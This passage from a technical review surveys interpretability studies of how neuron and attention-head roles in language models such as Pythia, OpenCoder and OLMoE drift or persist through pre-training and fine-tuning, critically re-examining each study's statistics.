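A feature with shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 at three checkpoints has no effect at the first and equal effects at the other two.

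In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and stayed stable until the last checkpoint, at 286 billion. Most of the important features were shared between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, but many others mattered at only one of those checkpoints, so the features changed after accuracy had levelled off. The importance of a detector for plural nouns that denote people, such as "students", was split 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 between the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. For a detector for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", the split was 0.00, 0.18 and 0.82.

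The features also became more general. Early ones often detected single tokens or word endings, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones detected grammatical classes. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, features for single languages gradually gave way to features shared between languages. OpenCoder's rosters changed in a similar way. Its vocabulary has two tokens for `for`, one for the start of a line and one for indented code. At the first checkpoint, the rosters for these two tokens had 44% of the overlap that two sets of prompts for the same token would give. By the end, they had 59%. The overlap rose for all 12 constructs that Wilam could test this way.

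A feature can persist while the neurons that contribute to it change, so these results are compatible with turnover among neurons. Wilam interprets them as evidence that a model's representations consolidate while its neurons do not. Many of the features in Pythia-1B fit that interpretation, but others only became important after accuracy had levelled off, so the results don't show that features in general become fixed.

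### Drift from training noise

Wilam considers five possible causes for neurons continuing to change after the loss at these positions has stopped falling: random diffusion, displacement by new learning, branching, movement between equivalent implementations, and weight decay. He wrote this discussion after reading the record and presents none of it as a result.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, showed mathematically how random diffusion can happen. Their network turns an input $x$ into hidden activations $Ux$ and then into an output $WUx$, with no nonlinear step, and learns to reproduce its input. It trains on one example at a time and minimises

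$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - WUx\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\left(\lVert W\rVert^2 + \lVert U\rVert^2\right)$$

where the second term penalises large weights and $\gamma$ sets its strength.

This network has many equally good solutions. For any rotation $Q$, replacing $U$ by $QU$ and $W$ by $WQ^{T}$ keeps the output and the size of the weights the same but changes which inputs each hidden unit responds to. With two hidden units, a quarter turn swaps what the units respond to, up to a change of sign.

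Training moves the network through these solutions in two stages. Each example pushes the weights slightly off the set of best solutions, and the average gradient pulls them back, so these deviations stay small. While the weights are off the set, however, the gradient also has a small component along it. Nothing reverses the movement in that direction, so it accumulates into a random walk. For random inputs with $n$ independent dimensions, the rate at which the hidden response to a given input rotates is

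$$D = \frac{\eta^3\gamma^4}{16(1-\gamma)}(n-1)(n+2)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate makes the drift eight times as fast. With no penalty on the weights, there is no drift at all.

The penalty matters because, without it, this network could reproduce every input perfectly and no example would change the weights. Other networks can drift without a penalty. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied networks with too few hidden units to reproduce the whole input, which therefore learn to ignore part of it. The ignored part kept producing small errors that were enough to cause drift, and the drift was faster when that part varied more or had more dimensions. A language model can never predict every token of its training text, so it always has a source of such errors.

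Pashakhanloo and Koulakov also found that responses to frequent inputs drift more slowly, as experiments on the mouse olfactory cortex had suggested. This prediction failed when Wilam tested it on OpenCoder. The correlation between how often a construct occurs in Python code and how many of its roster members stay had a median of −0.07 over the 19 early intervals, and was −0.03 in later training. A pilot study of 30 constructs had found a correlation of +0.54, but this did not replicate with 162 constructs.

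The failure is only limited evidence against the theory. When a frequent input makes up a small share $\alpha$ of the examples, the theory predicts a drift rate proportional to $1 + \tfrac{7}{4}\alpha$ for that input and $1 + 3\alpha$ for the others. At a share of 10%, the frequent input drifts about 10% more slowly, but at 1% the difference is only about 1%. Any single Python construct is probably a small share of OpenCoder's training text, so the effect could be too small to see even if the theory applied. The formula also assumes a linear network trained with plain gradient descent, whereas OpenCoder is nonlinear and was very probably trained with a more complex optimiser.

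The slowdown is a more serious problem, because free diffusion at a constant learning rate should continue at a steady pace. The weights of layer 12 also moved less than free diffusion would predict. With an optimiser like AdamW, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If successive steps were independent, the distance after $n$ steps would be about $\eta\sqrt{n}$. Wilam compared the actual movement with this value:

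- Over 1,000 steps, it was 0.51 to 0.67 of the value for a free random walk.
- Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, it was 0.65 early in training and 0.30 late.

He concludes that successive steps increasingly cancel each other out, as if the weights were wandering within a gradually shrinking region. But the steps might also have become smaller, since Adam-type optimisers take smaller steps when the gradients keep changing sign. The late checkpoints are too far apart to distinguish the two explanations. The weights of the neurons on the rosters moved almost exactly as far as those of random neurons in the same layer, so the whole layer was moving, not just the neurons involved in the constructs.

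A different theory of drift does predict a slowdown. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) trained small networks to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor, and continued training long after the loss had levelled off. The proportion of active units kept falling, and the units' responses changed more and more slowly. They attribute this to a bias in the noise, which gradually moves the network towards flatter solutions, where small changes in the weights affect the loss less. Once the solutions stop getting flatter, the responses keep changing but without any overall trend. Nearly all of their 1,151 simulations, with different tasks and learning rules, had this slow phase. With Adam, it appeared even without added noise.

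OpenCoder's training partly fits this sequence. The neurons' raw responses to most constructs shrank while the loss was flat. The shrinking stopped for 90 constructs, mostly between 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, but the membership of the neuron sets kept changing afterwards. Wilam did not measure how flat the solutions were, so the similarity is only suggestive. The model's loss on its whole training text was also still falling, so ordinary learning could have caused some of the change.

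### Displacement, branching and interchangeable neurons

Ordinary learning could change a construct's neuron set by reusing its neurons for something else. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* describes a similar proposal from neuroscience, that drift in the brain is an unavoidable result of storing new memories over old ones.

In OpenCoder, the share of neurons that belonged to no construct's set fell from 23% at the first checkpoint to 11% by the end. Constructs also lost slightly more members when the other constructs' sets were growing faster, with a correlation of 0.09 that was positive in 18 of 19 intervals. But if constructs were competing for neurons, neurons with many roles should be the least stable, and Wilam found the opposite. Turnover also did not track how quickly each layer filled up.

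The test covers only a fraction of the possible competition. OpenCoder learned from code in 607 languages, and Wilam followed 169 constructs from one of them, so his measurements would not show displacement by anything else the model learned. Pashakhanloo's result also raises the possibility that text unrelated to a construct disturbs its neurons even when the model learns nothing new from that text.

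Branching would be a more orderly kind of change, in which a neuron's response spreads to related constructs as its response to the original one weakens. Cammarata has suggested that this happens in vision models. Wilam seemed at first to find it too. When a neuron left one construct's roster, its response to constructs that share a token with the original rose 1.41 to 1.77 times as often as expected by chance.

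The prompts were responsible, because many of the `for` prompts contain `range` while their comparison prompts do not, so neurons that respond to `range` can end up on the roster for `for`. When Wilam excluded pairs of constructs with this imbalance, the figures fell to between 0.65 and 0.86, below chance. He found no support for branching, but the test doesn't rule it out because the prompts can't separate related constructs from shared wording.

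Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, could move weights even where the gradient is zero. OpenCoder's developers did not release their optimiser settings, but at the software's default setting, decay would account for only a small part of the measured movement. The weights in layer 12 also grew by more than 80% overall, rather than shrinking. Decay could still matter indirectly, as it does in Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's network, where the penalty on the weights creates the noise that drives the drift.

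Wilam considers the best-supported explanation to be that many different sets of neurons can do the same job, and training moves the model between them. This fits the findings that performance stays stable, old rosters lose importance and some neurons return. Copying experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues provide independent support, because they revealed several interchangeable routes for one task within a single finished model. The explanation does not identify what moves the model from one set to another, though Wilam suggests training noise. It also does not explain why the model should rely more on its current roster as training goes on, if that increase is real, since interchangeable sets should matter about equally.

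Wilam argues that separating the causes would require training the same model twice on the same text, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. If noise drives the turnover, it should slow when the learning rate falls, even with the same text. OpenCoder's record can't test this because its learning rate fell only on a short side branch, where the mix of training text changed at the same time. The checkpoints would also have to start earlier. By step 1,000, 167 of the 169 constructs already had half of their total squared response in 5% of the neurons, so the record doesn't show how the neuron sets that later changed first formed.

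## Small circuits in which attention heads change and neurons mostly stay

Wilam's lists contain thousands of neurons, so a small stable group at the top of the ranking could go unnoticed. Researchers who study circuits look for such groups directly. A circuit is the small set of attention heads and neurons that causes one behaviour. Changing their activations changes the behaviour, while changing the rest of the model has little effect on it. Some studies identify only the heads and whole MLP blocks in a circuit, so they can't show whether individual neurons stay in it.

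### Heads that exchange roles

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues used these coarser units in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) to follow circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on a task when everything outside it received activations from a misleading prompt.

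One task was to identify the indirect object. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the name that occurs once. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 began to copy the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. In a task about sequences of years, the main head that makes the next item in a series more likely (such as "12" after "11") stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a head six layers later began to do it more. The model's performance on both tasks remained roughly stable.

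To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished model identifies the indirect object. They found three steps, described here from the output backwards:

- Some heads copy "Mary" to the output, and others lower the score of "John".
- Another group of heads steers the copying heads away from the repeated name.
- Earlier heads detect that "John" has already occurred and pass this on to the steering heads.

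They then scored each step at each checkpoint by dividing the effect of the heads that pass a test for the relevant role by the effect of all heads that could contribute to that step. For example, if all the heads that feed the copying heads have a combined effect of 4 units on the preference for "Mary", and the recognised steering heads account for 2.4 of them, the score is 60%. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the step closest to the output. The scores did not change dramatically when heads exchanged roles.

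The tests pick out the heads afresh at every checkpoint, so the score measures whether the roles remain filled, whichever heads fill them. It is evidence that the function persists, but any number of the heads could have changed. At a score of 50%, heads with no recognised role still account for half of a step. Tigges and colleagues also scored only checkpoints where every type of head was already present, so their results could not show whether the model handled the task differently earlier in training.

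### An earlier state that the finished circuit conceals

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examined that earlier period on the same task. Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters all go through a phase of favouring the repeated name. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M favoured the correct name in only 31.7% of prompts, although its loss on ordinary text was falling throughout.

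Dahiya and Blondin found a set of heads already copying the repeated name at this point. They chose the heads using one group of prompts and tested them on another by replacing each head's output with its average over prompts with no repeated name. This improved the correct name's position relative to the repeated one in all three models. When they changed the name that these heads read at its first mention, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name, so the heads were copying a particular name and not just reacting to repetition.

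In the finished 160M model, head 9 of layer 8 does the most to suppress the repeated name. At step 2,000 it was almost idle, with less than 1% of its attention on the name's second mention. That share rose to 85% by step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training. Dahiya and Blondin put only this head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. Accuracy rose to 68.7%, and the preference for the correct name moved 35% of the way to its final value.

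The suppressing head has the same layer and index throughout training, but its role at the end doesn't reveal its role at step 2,000. A researcher who traced the finished circuit's heads back through training would find this one nearly inactive, and could miss the heads that were causing the errors. Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in larger Pythia models, GPT-2 and OLMo, but their detailed account of copying and suppression covers only the three Pythia models. They don't know why copying develops first.

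### Agreement neurons in eleven training runs

Yao and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement by following individual neurons as well as attention heads in one run of Pythia-1B and ten of Pythia-410M. Pythia-1B handled 99.0% of the sentence pairs correctly by step 2,000, within the first 2% of training. Its accuracy was 94.8% at the end, when its errors involved prompts such as "The guard near the doctors", whose second noun differs in number from the subject. The smaller models also stayed accurate, with a median of 91.7% at the end.

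Meanwhile, the number of neurons behind the behaviour fell sharply. Yao and colleagues measured this with $k_{50}$, the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that gives half of the control over the verb, counting neurons by their activations at the subject noun. For Pythia-1B and five of the ten smaller runs, the table shows the size of the list of these neurons and how many from the step 50,000 list were still on the final one.

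| Run | Step 2,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 | Kept from step 50,000 to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 | 29 of 41 |
| 410M, seed 0 | 766 | 55 | 15 | 14 | 12 | 12 of 14 |
| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 | 29 of 58 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 | 34 of 36 |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 | 0 of 12 |
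| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 | 1 of 35 |

In Pythia-1B, 555 neurons mattered at step 2,000, but only 70 of them still mattered at step 5,000. The set became more stable once it was small. Of the 21 neurons that mattered at step 18,000, 18 still did at the end of training, 125,000 steps later.

Yao and colleagues report a median overlap of 85% for the ten smaller runs, but this measure does not account for neurons that leave as a list shrinks. Ordinary retention, the share of neurons listed at step 50,000 that were still listed at the end, does account for them and can be calculated from the published counts. In the eight runs other than seeds 3 and 4, it ranged from 50% to 100%, with a median of 87%. In the two runs at 50%, the lists halved in length and gained no new neurons.

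Seeds 3 and 4 are the exceptions. Their neuron lists grew again when their training loss spiked, around steps 83,000 and 123,000, and afterwards had almost nothing in common with the lists from step 50,000. Seed 4 also lost much of its ability to handle agreement. It relearned the skill, but training ended before the list of neurons supporting it could shrink again. Seed 3 handled agreement no worse than before, even though all 12 neurons from step 50,000 had dropped off its list.

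In seed 3, then, the small causal set of neurons turned over completely, yet the network still handled agreement. The original neurons were therefore not the only ones suited to the task, despite their high retention in the other runs. They persisted as long as nothing disrupted training severely.

The evidence is also specific to the prompts, which Yao and colleagues built from 16 subject nouns and six prepositions. They don't report a noise ceiling.

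### How the neurons are rerouted

The neurons at the subject noun help represent whether it is singular or plural. An attention head then has to move this information to the end of the phrase, where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues scored each head on the same two tests as the neurons, necessity and sufficiency, and used the lower score. In Pythia-1B, three heads accounted for most of this transfer.

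| Step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | Below 3.6% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

To see which head a neuron worked through, Yao and colleagues swapped in its activation from the partner sentence and measured how far the verb preference moved. They then repeated the swap while holding what one head, $h$, carried from that position at its original value. The part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head:

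$$\mathrm{RSuff}_{n\to h} = \mathrm{Suff}(n) - \mathrm{Suff}(n;\ h\ \text{blocked})$$

Suppose that swapping one neuron moves the preference 4% of the way towards the partner sentence's verb, but only 1% when the head in layer 13 is blocked. Then three of the four percentage points of this effect pass through that head.

Early in training, the leading neurons worked mainly through head 7 of layer 15. Later, those in layers before 13 had mixed routes, and by the end most of them worked through head 7 of layer 13. In this rerouting, the neurons stay in the circuit but a different head carries their information onwards. A change in the heads' weights could be enough to cause this, without any change in the neurons' outputs, because every head in a later layer can read what a neuron adds to the residual stream. Yao and colleagues did not test whether the neurons' own weights changed too.

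By the definitions used so far, the subject neurons persist, because the same positions remain on the list and still contribute to agreement. The heads turn over, because a head that once carried little of the information replaces the one that carried most of it. At step 5,000, the new head took almost all of its information from the subject noun, but by the end it also took about half as much from the preposition as from the noun.

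Only the neurons on the subject side persisted. The heads and MLP in a Pythia layer run in parallel, and layer 15 is the last layer of Pythia-1B, so no neuron can receive the output of a head in layer 15. While those heads dominated, they sent the subject's number directly to the output. Neurons in layers 14 and 15 could become part of this route only as the head in layer 13 took over.

Most of the subject neurons stayed, and the circuit also appears to have gained a set of neurons at the end of the phrase. The compact circuit that Yao and colleagues built for the final checkpoint consists of the layer-13 head, ten neurons at the subject, and eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 at the end of the phrase. Fixing these components at their average activations removed 78% of the preference for the correct verb.

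### How strong the contrast with heads is

None of the eleven models had the same three leading heads at steps 2,000 and 143,000. This comparison can exaggerate turnover, because the third-ranked head often contributes little. In Pythia-1B, the third head scored 7.2% at step 2,000 and 6.4% at the end. The leading head is more informative, and it was the same at both steps in four of the ten smaller runs. In seed 1, the same head scored 89.9% at step 2,000 and 80.7% at the end. The leading head changed in the other six runs and in Pythia-1B, usually to one in a different layer.

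The comparison of heads also starts earlier, at step 2,000, shortly before the neuron lists lost most of their members too, while the 85% for neurons covers only checkpoints after step 8,000. In Pythia-1B, heads and neurons still differ when compared over the same steps. Between steps 8,000 and 18,000 the leading head changed, but every neuron on the later list had been on the earlier one. After step 18,000 the leading head stayed the same too. The ten smaller runs are weaker evidence for this difference, because the published rankings of their heads cover only the two endpoints.

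*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) studied factual recall in OLMo-7B and classified the roles of the model's components during pre-training. It found the highest turnover among attention heads, while the feed-forward networks (the MLPs) were more stable. This agrees with the Pythia-1B result at a coarser level, but it does not establish that individual neurons persist.

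The semantic-role circuits that Aljaafari and colleagues studied are equally coarse, but they are more relevant to whether a circuit with a stable structure also has a stable function. The researchers measured how much of the model's performance remained when only the circuit was active. For the beneficiary role, this share rose sharply at step 50,000, then fell and partly recovered, although the circuit's size and connection density changed smoothly. So a stable list of components may account for much of the behaviour at one checkpoint and much less at the next.

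The timings Aljaafari and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that a circuit's structure settles before the model comes to depend on it. The instrument circuit became indispensable at step 32 and settled at step 128, while the time circuit became indispensable at step 512 and settled at step 5,000. The location circuit did both at step 128, and the beneficiary circuit never met the criterion for being indispensable.

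They also conclude that the circuits emerge gradually, partly because their estimates of when a sudden change might have happened are so uncertain. For the time circuit, the interval runs from step 128 to step 114,000. With an interval that wide, we can't tell from the data when a change happened, but a sudden one could still have taken place.

### Why a few dozen neurons can persist while thousands do not

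In the runs without loss spikes, the short agreement lists kept a median of 87% of their members over the last 93,000 steps. OpenCoder's lists of 7,373 neurons kept less than half of theirs over 50,000 to 100,000 steps. Both findings can be correct, because the studies scored neurons by different rules and selected very different numbers of them from different parts of the ranking.

A short causal list contains the neurons with the strongest effects, and in Pythia-1B these neurons came to account for a larger share of the effect during training. Yao and colleagues measured how much the top 16 neurons and the top 1,024 each added to the heads' existing control over the verb. The top 16 supplied 12% to 18% of what the larger group added at step 2,000, and 52% to 65% by the end of training. A neuron that far ahead of the others has to lose much more of its effect to drop off the list than a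 lower-ranked neuron does.

The lower ranks also depend more on the details of the scoring. Yao and colleagues scored Pythia-1B in two ways, which differed in whether a neuron received credit for effects that pass through later MLPs. The two rankings agreed on 42 of the top 50 neurons but on only 356 of the top 1,024. The model was the same in both cases, so disagreement of this kind has nothing to do with training. (Another choice, between a neuron's own activation and the difference between two prompts, mattered much less. It left the order of the top 50 unchanged.)

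The ten runs of Pythia-410M allow a rough test of how list size affects persistence, with the task, scoring rule and stage of training held constant. At step 8,000, six runs had fewer than 60 neurons on the list, and 92% to 100% of these had also been on the list at step 5,000. In seeds 4 and 5, which still had more than 300 neurons on the list, only 52% and 59% had been there at step 5,000. Part of the gap arises because the short lists had just shrunk from longer ones, which makes a high share easier to reach. But the long lists had hardly changed in length, and only 51% and 57% of the neurons on them at step 5,000 were still there at step 8,000. Large sets can therefore change quickly even when a causal rule selects them.

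Small fluctuations near the cutoff can't explain most of the departures in OpenCoder, but the scoring rule may explain some of them. If a neuron that Wilam selected for its response has little effect on the next token, that response can drift without making the model's predictions worse. A change in one of the leading agreement neurons would be more likely to cause errors, so training would tend to reverse it. This explanation is plausible but untested, and in seed 3 the model came to rely on other neurons despite that pressure.

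None of these studies applies both scoring rules to one model, so the effects of list size, scoring rule, task and model cannot be fully separated. A direct test would rank the neurons of Pythia-1B by both rules at the same checkpoints, then track about the top 30 and the top several thousand in each ranking. If the top 30 persisted under both rules, position in the ranking would be the main explanation. If they persisted only under the causal rule, a strong causal effect would matter more than a high rank.

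## Neuron importance inside experts, and after pre-training ends

In an ordinary transformer, the only modules are those researchers define by choosing a cutoff. A mixture-of-experts model also has groups of neurons, called experts, that its designers fixed before training. OLMoE, an open model, has 16 layers, each with 64 experts of 1,024 neurons. In each layer, the router picks eight experts per token. Neurons can't move between experts, so researchers can check whether an expert keeps its role while the neurons inside it change theirs.

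### Experts and their neurons during pre-training

In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two models from scratch, Switch Transformer and T5. Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts. T5 has ordinary MLPs, so they grouped its neurons by related activations and treated each group as an expert. They scored each neuron by how well its activation distinguished, for example, true facts from false ones or one sense of a word from another, then averaged the scores of an expert's neurons to score the expert.

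Zhang and colleagues then compared the rankings at neighbouring checkpoints using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is unchanged and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The expert rankings reached a correlation of 0.9 after about 15% of training, while the neuron rankings did so only after about 75%. They concluded that a transformer first forms a coarse modular structure and then learns the finer functions of individual neurons.

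Averaging alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The average of a random group fluctuates less than a single neuron's score, but random groups also differ less from one another, so their ranking may be no steadier. In Zhang and colleagues' data, random groups stabilised later than the experts, so the neurons in an expert must share something that changes slowly. In a mixture of experts, the router is one candidate, because it sends the same tokens to all of an expert's neurons.

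Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison on two larger models. They gave each neuron their routing-weighted score and each expert the sum of its neurons' scores. They used 34 checkpoints of OLMoE, about 36,000 steps apart on average, and seven of OpenMoE, 90 to 200 billion tokens apart. At each checkpoint, they ranked the neurons and experts in each layer on the same documents from eleven kinds of text. The figures for neighbouring checkpoints are medians, and those for the first and last checkpoints are means.

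| Model | Checkpoints compared | Correlation for neurons | Correlation for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Neighbouring | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| OpenMoE | Neighbouring | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| OLMoE | First and last | 0.337 | 0.433 |
| OpenMoE | First and last | 0.450 | 0.526 |

Between neighbouring checkpoints, the experts were more stable than the neurons in 99% of the OLMoE comparisons and 76% of the OpenMoE ones. But over the whole record, the expert rankings changed almost as much as the neuron rankings, so the expert stability that Zhou and colleagues emphasise holds only over short intervals.

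A rough calculation for OLMoE suggests why the two comparisons differ. If the change in each of the 33 intervals were unrelated to earlier changes, the correlations would roughly multiply, to about 0.7 for the experts and 0.13 for the neurons by the end. The actual correlation for experts is much lower, so the small changes in their ranking tend to add up in the same direction. For neurons it is higher, so some changes must reverse later, or part of the ranking must stay fixed.

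Zhang and colleagues' dates of 15% and 75% show only when the rankings began to change slowly relative to the spacing of the checkpoints. The rankings could still have changed a great deal afterwards. In OLMoE, a typical pair of neighbouring checkpoints passes their 0.9 threshold for both neurons and experts, yet the final neuron ranking only weakly resembles the first.

A correlation over all the neurons in a layer is also a poor guide to whether a roster persists, because a roster contains only the top of the ranking. If the scores at two checkpoints followed a bivariate normal distribution (two bell curves with a given correlation), a rank correlation of 0.939 would mean that about 65% of the top 1% stays in the top 1%, and 0.337 would mean about 7%. Real scores may behave differently at the top, but substantial turnover is clearly possible even with a correlation above 0.9.

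### Change where the router's load stays the same

The neuron rankings could have changed simply because the router began to use different experts. To test this, Zhou and colleagues searched for pairs of neighbouring checkpoints where at most 5% of the routing load in a layer moved between experts, but the neuron correlation for some kind of text was still below 0.90. They found 240 such cases in OLMoE and 27 in OpenMoE. On documents they had not used in the search, both conditions held again in 209 of the OLMoE cases and 22 of the OpenMoE cases.

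These cases show that neurons can reorganise while the experts' loads stay almost the same. They don't show how often this happens, because Zhou and colleagues selected them from about 6,000 comparisons. Routing can also change while the loads stay constant. Two experts could exchange half their tokens and still receive the same number, and their neurons would score differently because they were processing different text.

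The choice of documents doesn't fully explain the changes. In the OLMoE cases, Zhou and colleagues used one set of documents to find the 1% of neurons whose share of the layer's importance had changed most. On the other set, 89% of these neurons had changed in the same direction, compared with 71% of all neurons whose share had changed.

The degree of specialisation stayed almost constant while the neurons changed. After 20 billion tokens, OLMoE's top 6.25% of neurons for two samples of the same kind of text already overlapped by 71%, compared with 21% for different kinds of text. This gap stayed at 48 to 50 percentage points for the rest of pre-training. A researcher who measured only the separation between domains would therefore find a stable organisation and miss the turnover of neurons within it.

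The models depend on the neurons in these lists. When Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% of neurons for code from six finished models, including the instruction-tuned OLMoE, scores on two coding benchmarks fell to 0.4% or less. Removing a random 10% lowered the score on any task by at most 16 points. They didn't remove the neurons on an early list from a later checkpoint, which would have tested whether neurons that had dropped down the ranking still contributed to the task.

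### Neurons for facts in OLMo-7B and OLMoE

The routing-weighted score ignores whether a neuron helps the model answer correctly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, scored neurons by their effect on the correct answer. They compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model (one without experts) from the same laboratory, on 906 pairs of a subject and its correct answer. The pairs covered 12 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. The score of a neuron $v$ is

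$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + o_v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

where $w$ is the correct token, $x$ is the residual stream and $o_v$ is what the neuron adds to it. If the addition raises the probability of "Paris" from 20% to 22%, the score is about 0.095.

At each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the largest absolute scores and calculated the Jaccard index between each list and the next. Two random lists would have an index of about 0.5%. The retention figures in the table are converted from the published indices.

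| Model | Training step | Jaccard index | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | About 70,000 (its peak) | 10.2% | 19% |
| OLMo-7B | 600,000 | 4.9% | 9% |
| OLMoE | 70,000 | 27% | 43% |
| OLMoE | 200,000 | 17.1% | 29% |
| OLMoE | 1.2 million | 44.2% | 61% |

Wilam cites the result for OLMo-7B as an overlap of at most 10.2%. The number matches the original, but it is a Jaccard index, so the share of the list retained at the next checkpoint could be higher than that, up to 19%.

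The fall from 10.2% to 4.9% in OLMo-7B doesn't necessarily mean that turnover sped up, because the checkpoints from step 100,000 onward appear to be 100,000 steps apart, further than the early ones. For the same reason, the later rise in OLMoE probably reflects a real slowdown in turnover. OLMoE was still well short of lock-in, since about 39% of the list changed between the last two checkpoints.

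Wang and colleagues describe OLMoE's most important neurons as a core that training keeps reinforcing. As evidence, they report that 1% of the neurons received 49% of all increases in importance, compared with 26% in OLMo-7B. But they selected the 1% that had gained the most in each interval, so the neurons could have been different every time. The Jaccard figures are better evidence for a core. About 13% of the neurons on the OLMoE list at step 100,000 were still on it at step 300,000, which is far above chance but a small minority.

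The researchers attribute OLMoE's greater stability to its division into experts, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. OLMoE also trained on more code and mathematics, and it has half as many layers. The router also narrows the choice of neurons, since only those in the eight selected experts can affect a given token. If the router always chose the same experts for these facts, the list would come from an eighth of the neurons. Two random lists would then share 8% of their members instead of 1%, a Jaccard index of about 4%. The narrower choice can't account for indices of 17% to 44%, but it could explain part of OLMoE's advantage.

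Removing the current top 1% of neurons reduced the share of facts for which the right answer was among the model's ten most likely tokens. Averaged over the checkpoints, the share fell by 96% in OLMo-7B and by 35% in OLMoE. OLMo-7B thus depended almost completely on a set of neurons that would mostly be different by the next checkpoint. OpenCoder also relied on its current sets of top neurons, even as their members kept changing. Wang and colleagues argue that turnover makes a model fragile, but comparing two models that differ in so many other ways can't establish this.

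### Annealing, supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Developers often lower the learning rate towards the end of pre-training, which is called annealing. On OpenCoder's annealing branch, which ran from 1.57 to 1.67 trillion tokens, Wilam found that rosters changed more slowly for all 169 Python constructs when compared over equal numbers of steps.

Either the falling learning rate or the new mix of text on this branch could have slowed the turnover. In 7 of 23 series, the loss at positions where Python's grammar largely decides the next token ended clearly below its level in the main run, so the slowdown can't simply mean that the model had nothing left to learn about these constructs.

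Developers usually turn a pre-trained model into an assistant in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example answers, then direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. A further stage often follows. Zhou and colleagues compared neuron and expert rankings across these stages in OLMoE and Instella, another open mixture of experts. The table shows median correlations.

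| Change | OLMoE neurons | OLMoE experts | Instella neurons | Instella experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model to SFT | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.853 | 0.915 |
| SFT to DPO | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| DPO to the final model | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Zhou and colleagues summarise post-training with medians above 0.99, but those medians pool the three changes, two of which are tiny. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the reorganisation. Under the bivariate normal assumption, it would leave about 77% of the top 1% of neurons in place in OLMoE and only about half in Instella. DPO would leave more than 90% in place.

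The later changes also have little consistent direction. Zhou and colleagues measured how each neuron's share of its expert's importance changed, separately on two sets of documents. For the last two stages of Instella, the changes on the two sets correlated at only 0.15 and 0.18, so most of the small remaining change depended on the particular text.

This stability may partly reflect how little the weights moved. Post-training is usually much shorter than pre-training and often uses lower learning rates, so the model has less opportunity to reorganise. The correlations of 0.998 between SFT and DPO and 0.939 between two pre-training checkpoints therefore do not establish which kind of training disturbs neurons more per step. Dividing the change in the ranking by the distance the weights moved would give a fairer comparison.

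Two intermediate stages of Instella indicate that the type of training probably matters too. The base model went through a middle stage of training before it was complete, and the mean neuron correlations on either side of that stage were 0.917 and 0.930. The mean correlation for supervised fine-tuning was lower, at 0.849. Supervised fine-tuning therefore caused the larger reorganisation, although the three stages may also have differed in length and learning rate.

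The comparison between pre-training and post-training also combines different models. The OLMoE checkpoints come from two separate releases, one for each phase, and Zhou and colleagues paired OpenMoE's pre-training with Instella's post-training. They also gave every model plain text, without the chat format that assistants normally receive. Neurons that respond differently only in that format would not have affected the rankings, so the figures could understate post-training's effect in ordinary use.

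### Task circuits before and after fine-tuning

Task-specific lists of neurons can change much more than these correlations suggest. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared lists of 200 neurons in two small models before and after instruction tuning, and found that only 8.5% to 29% of the neurons were on both lists. The choice of prompts and small changes in score near the cutoff may account for some of this turnover.

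Coarser circuits change less. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem that it initially handled poorly, such as addition and least common multiples. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. At each of ten checkpoints, they identified the most important 5% of the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks.

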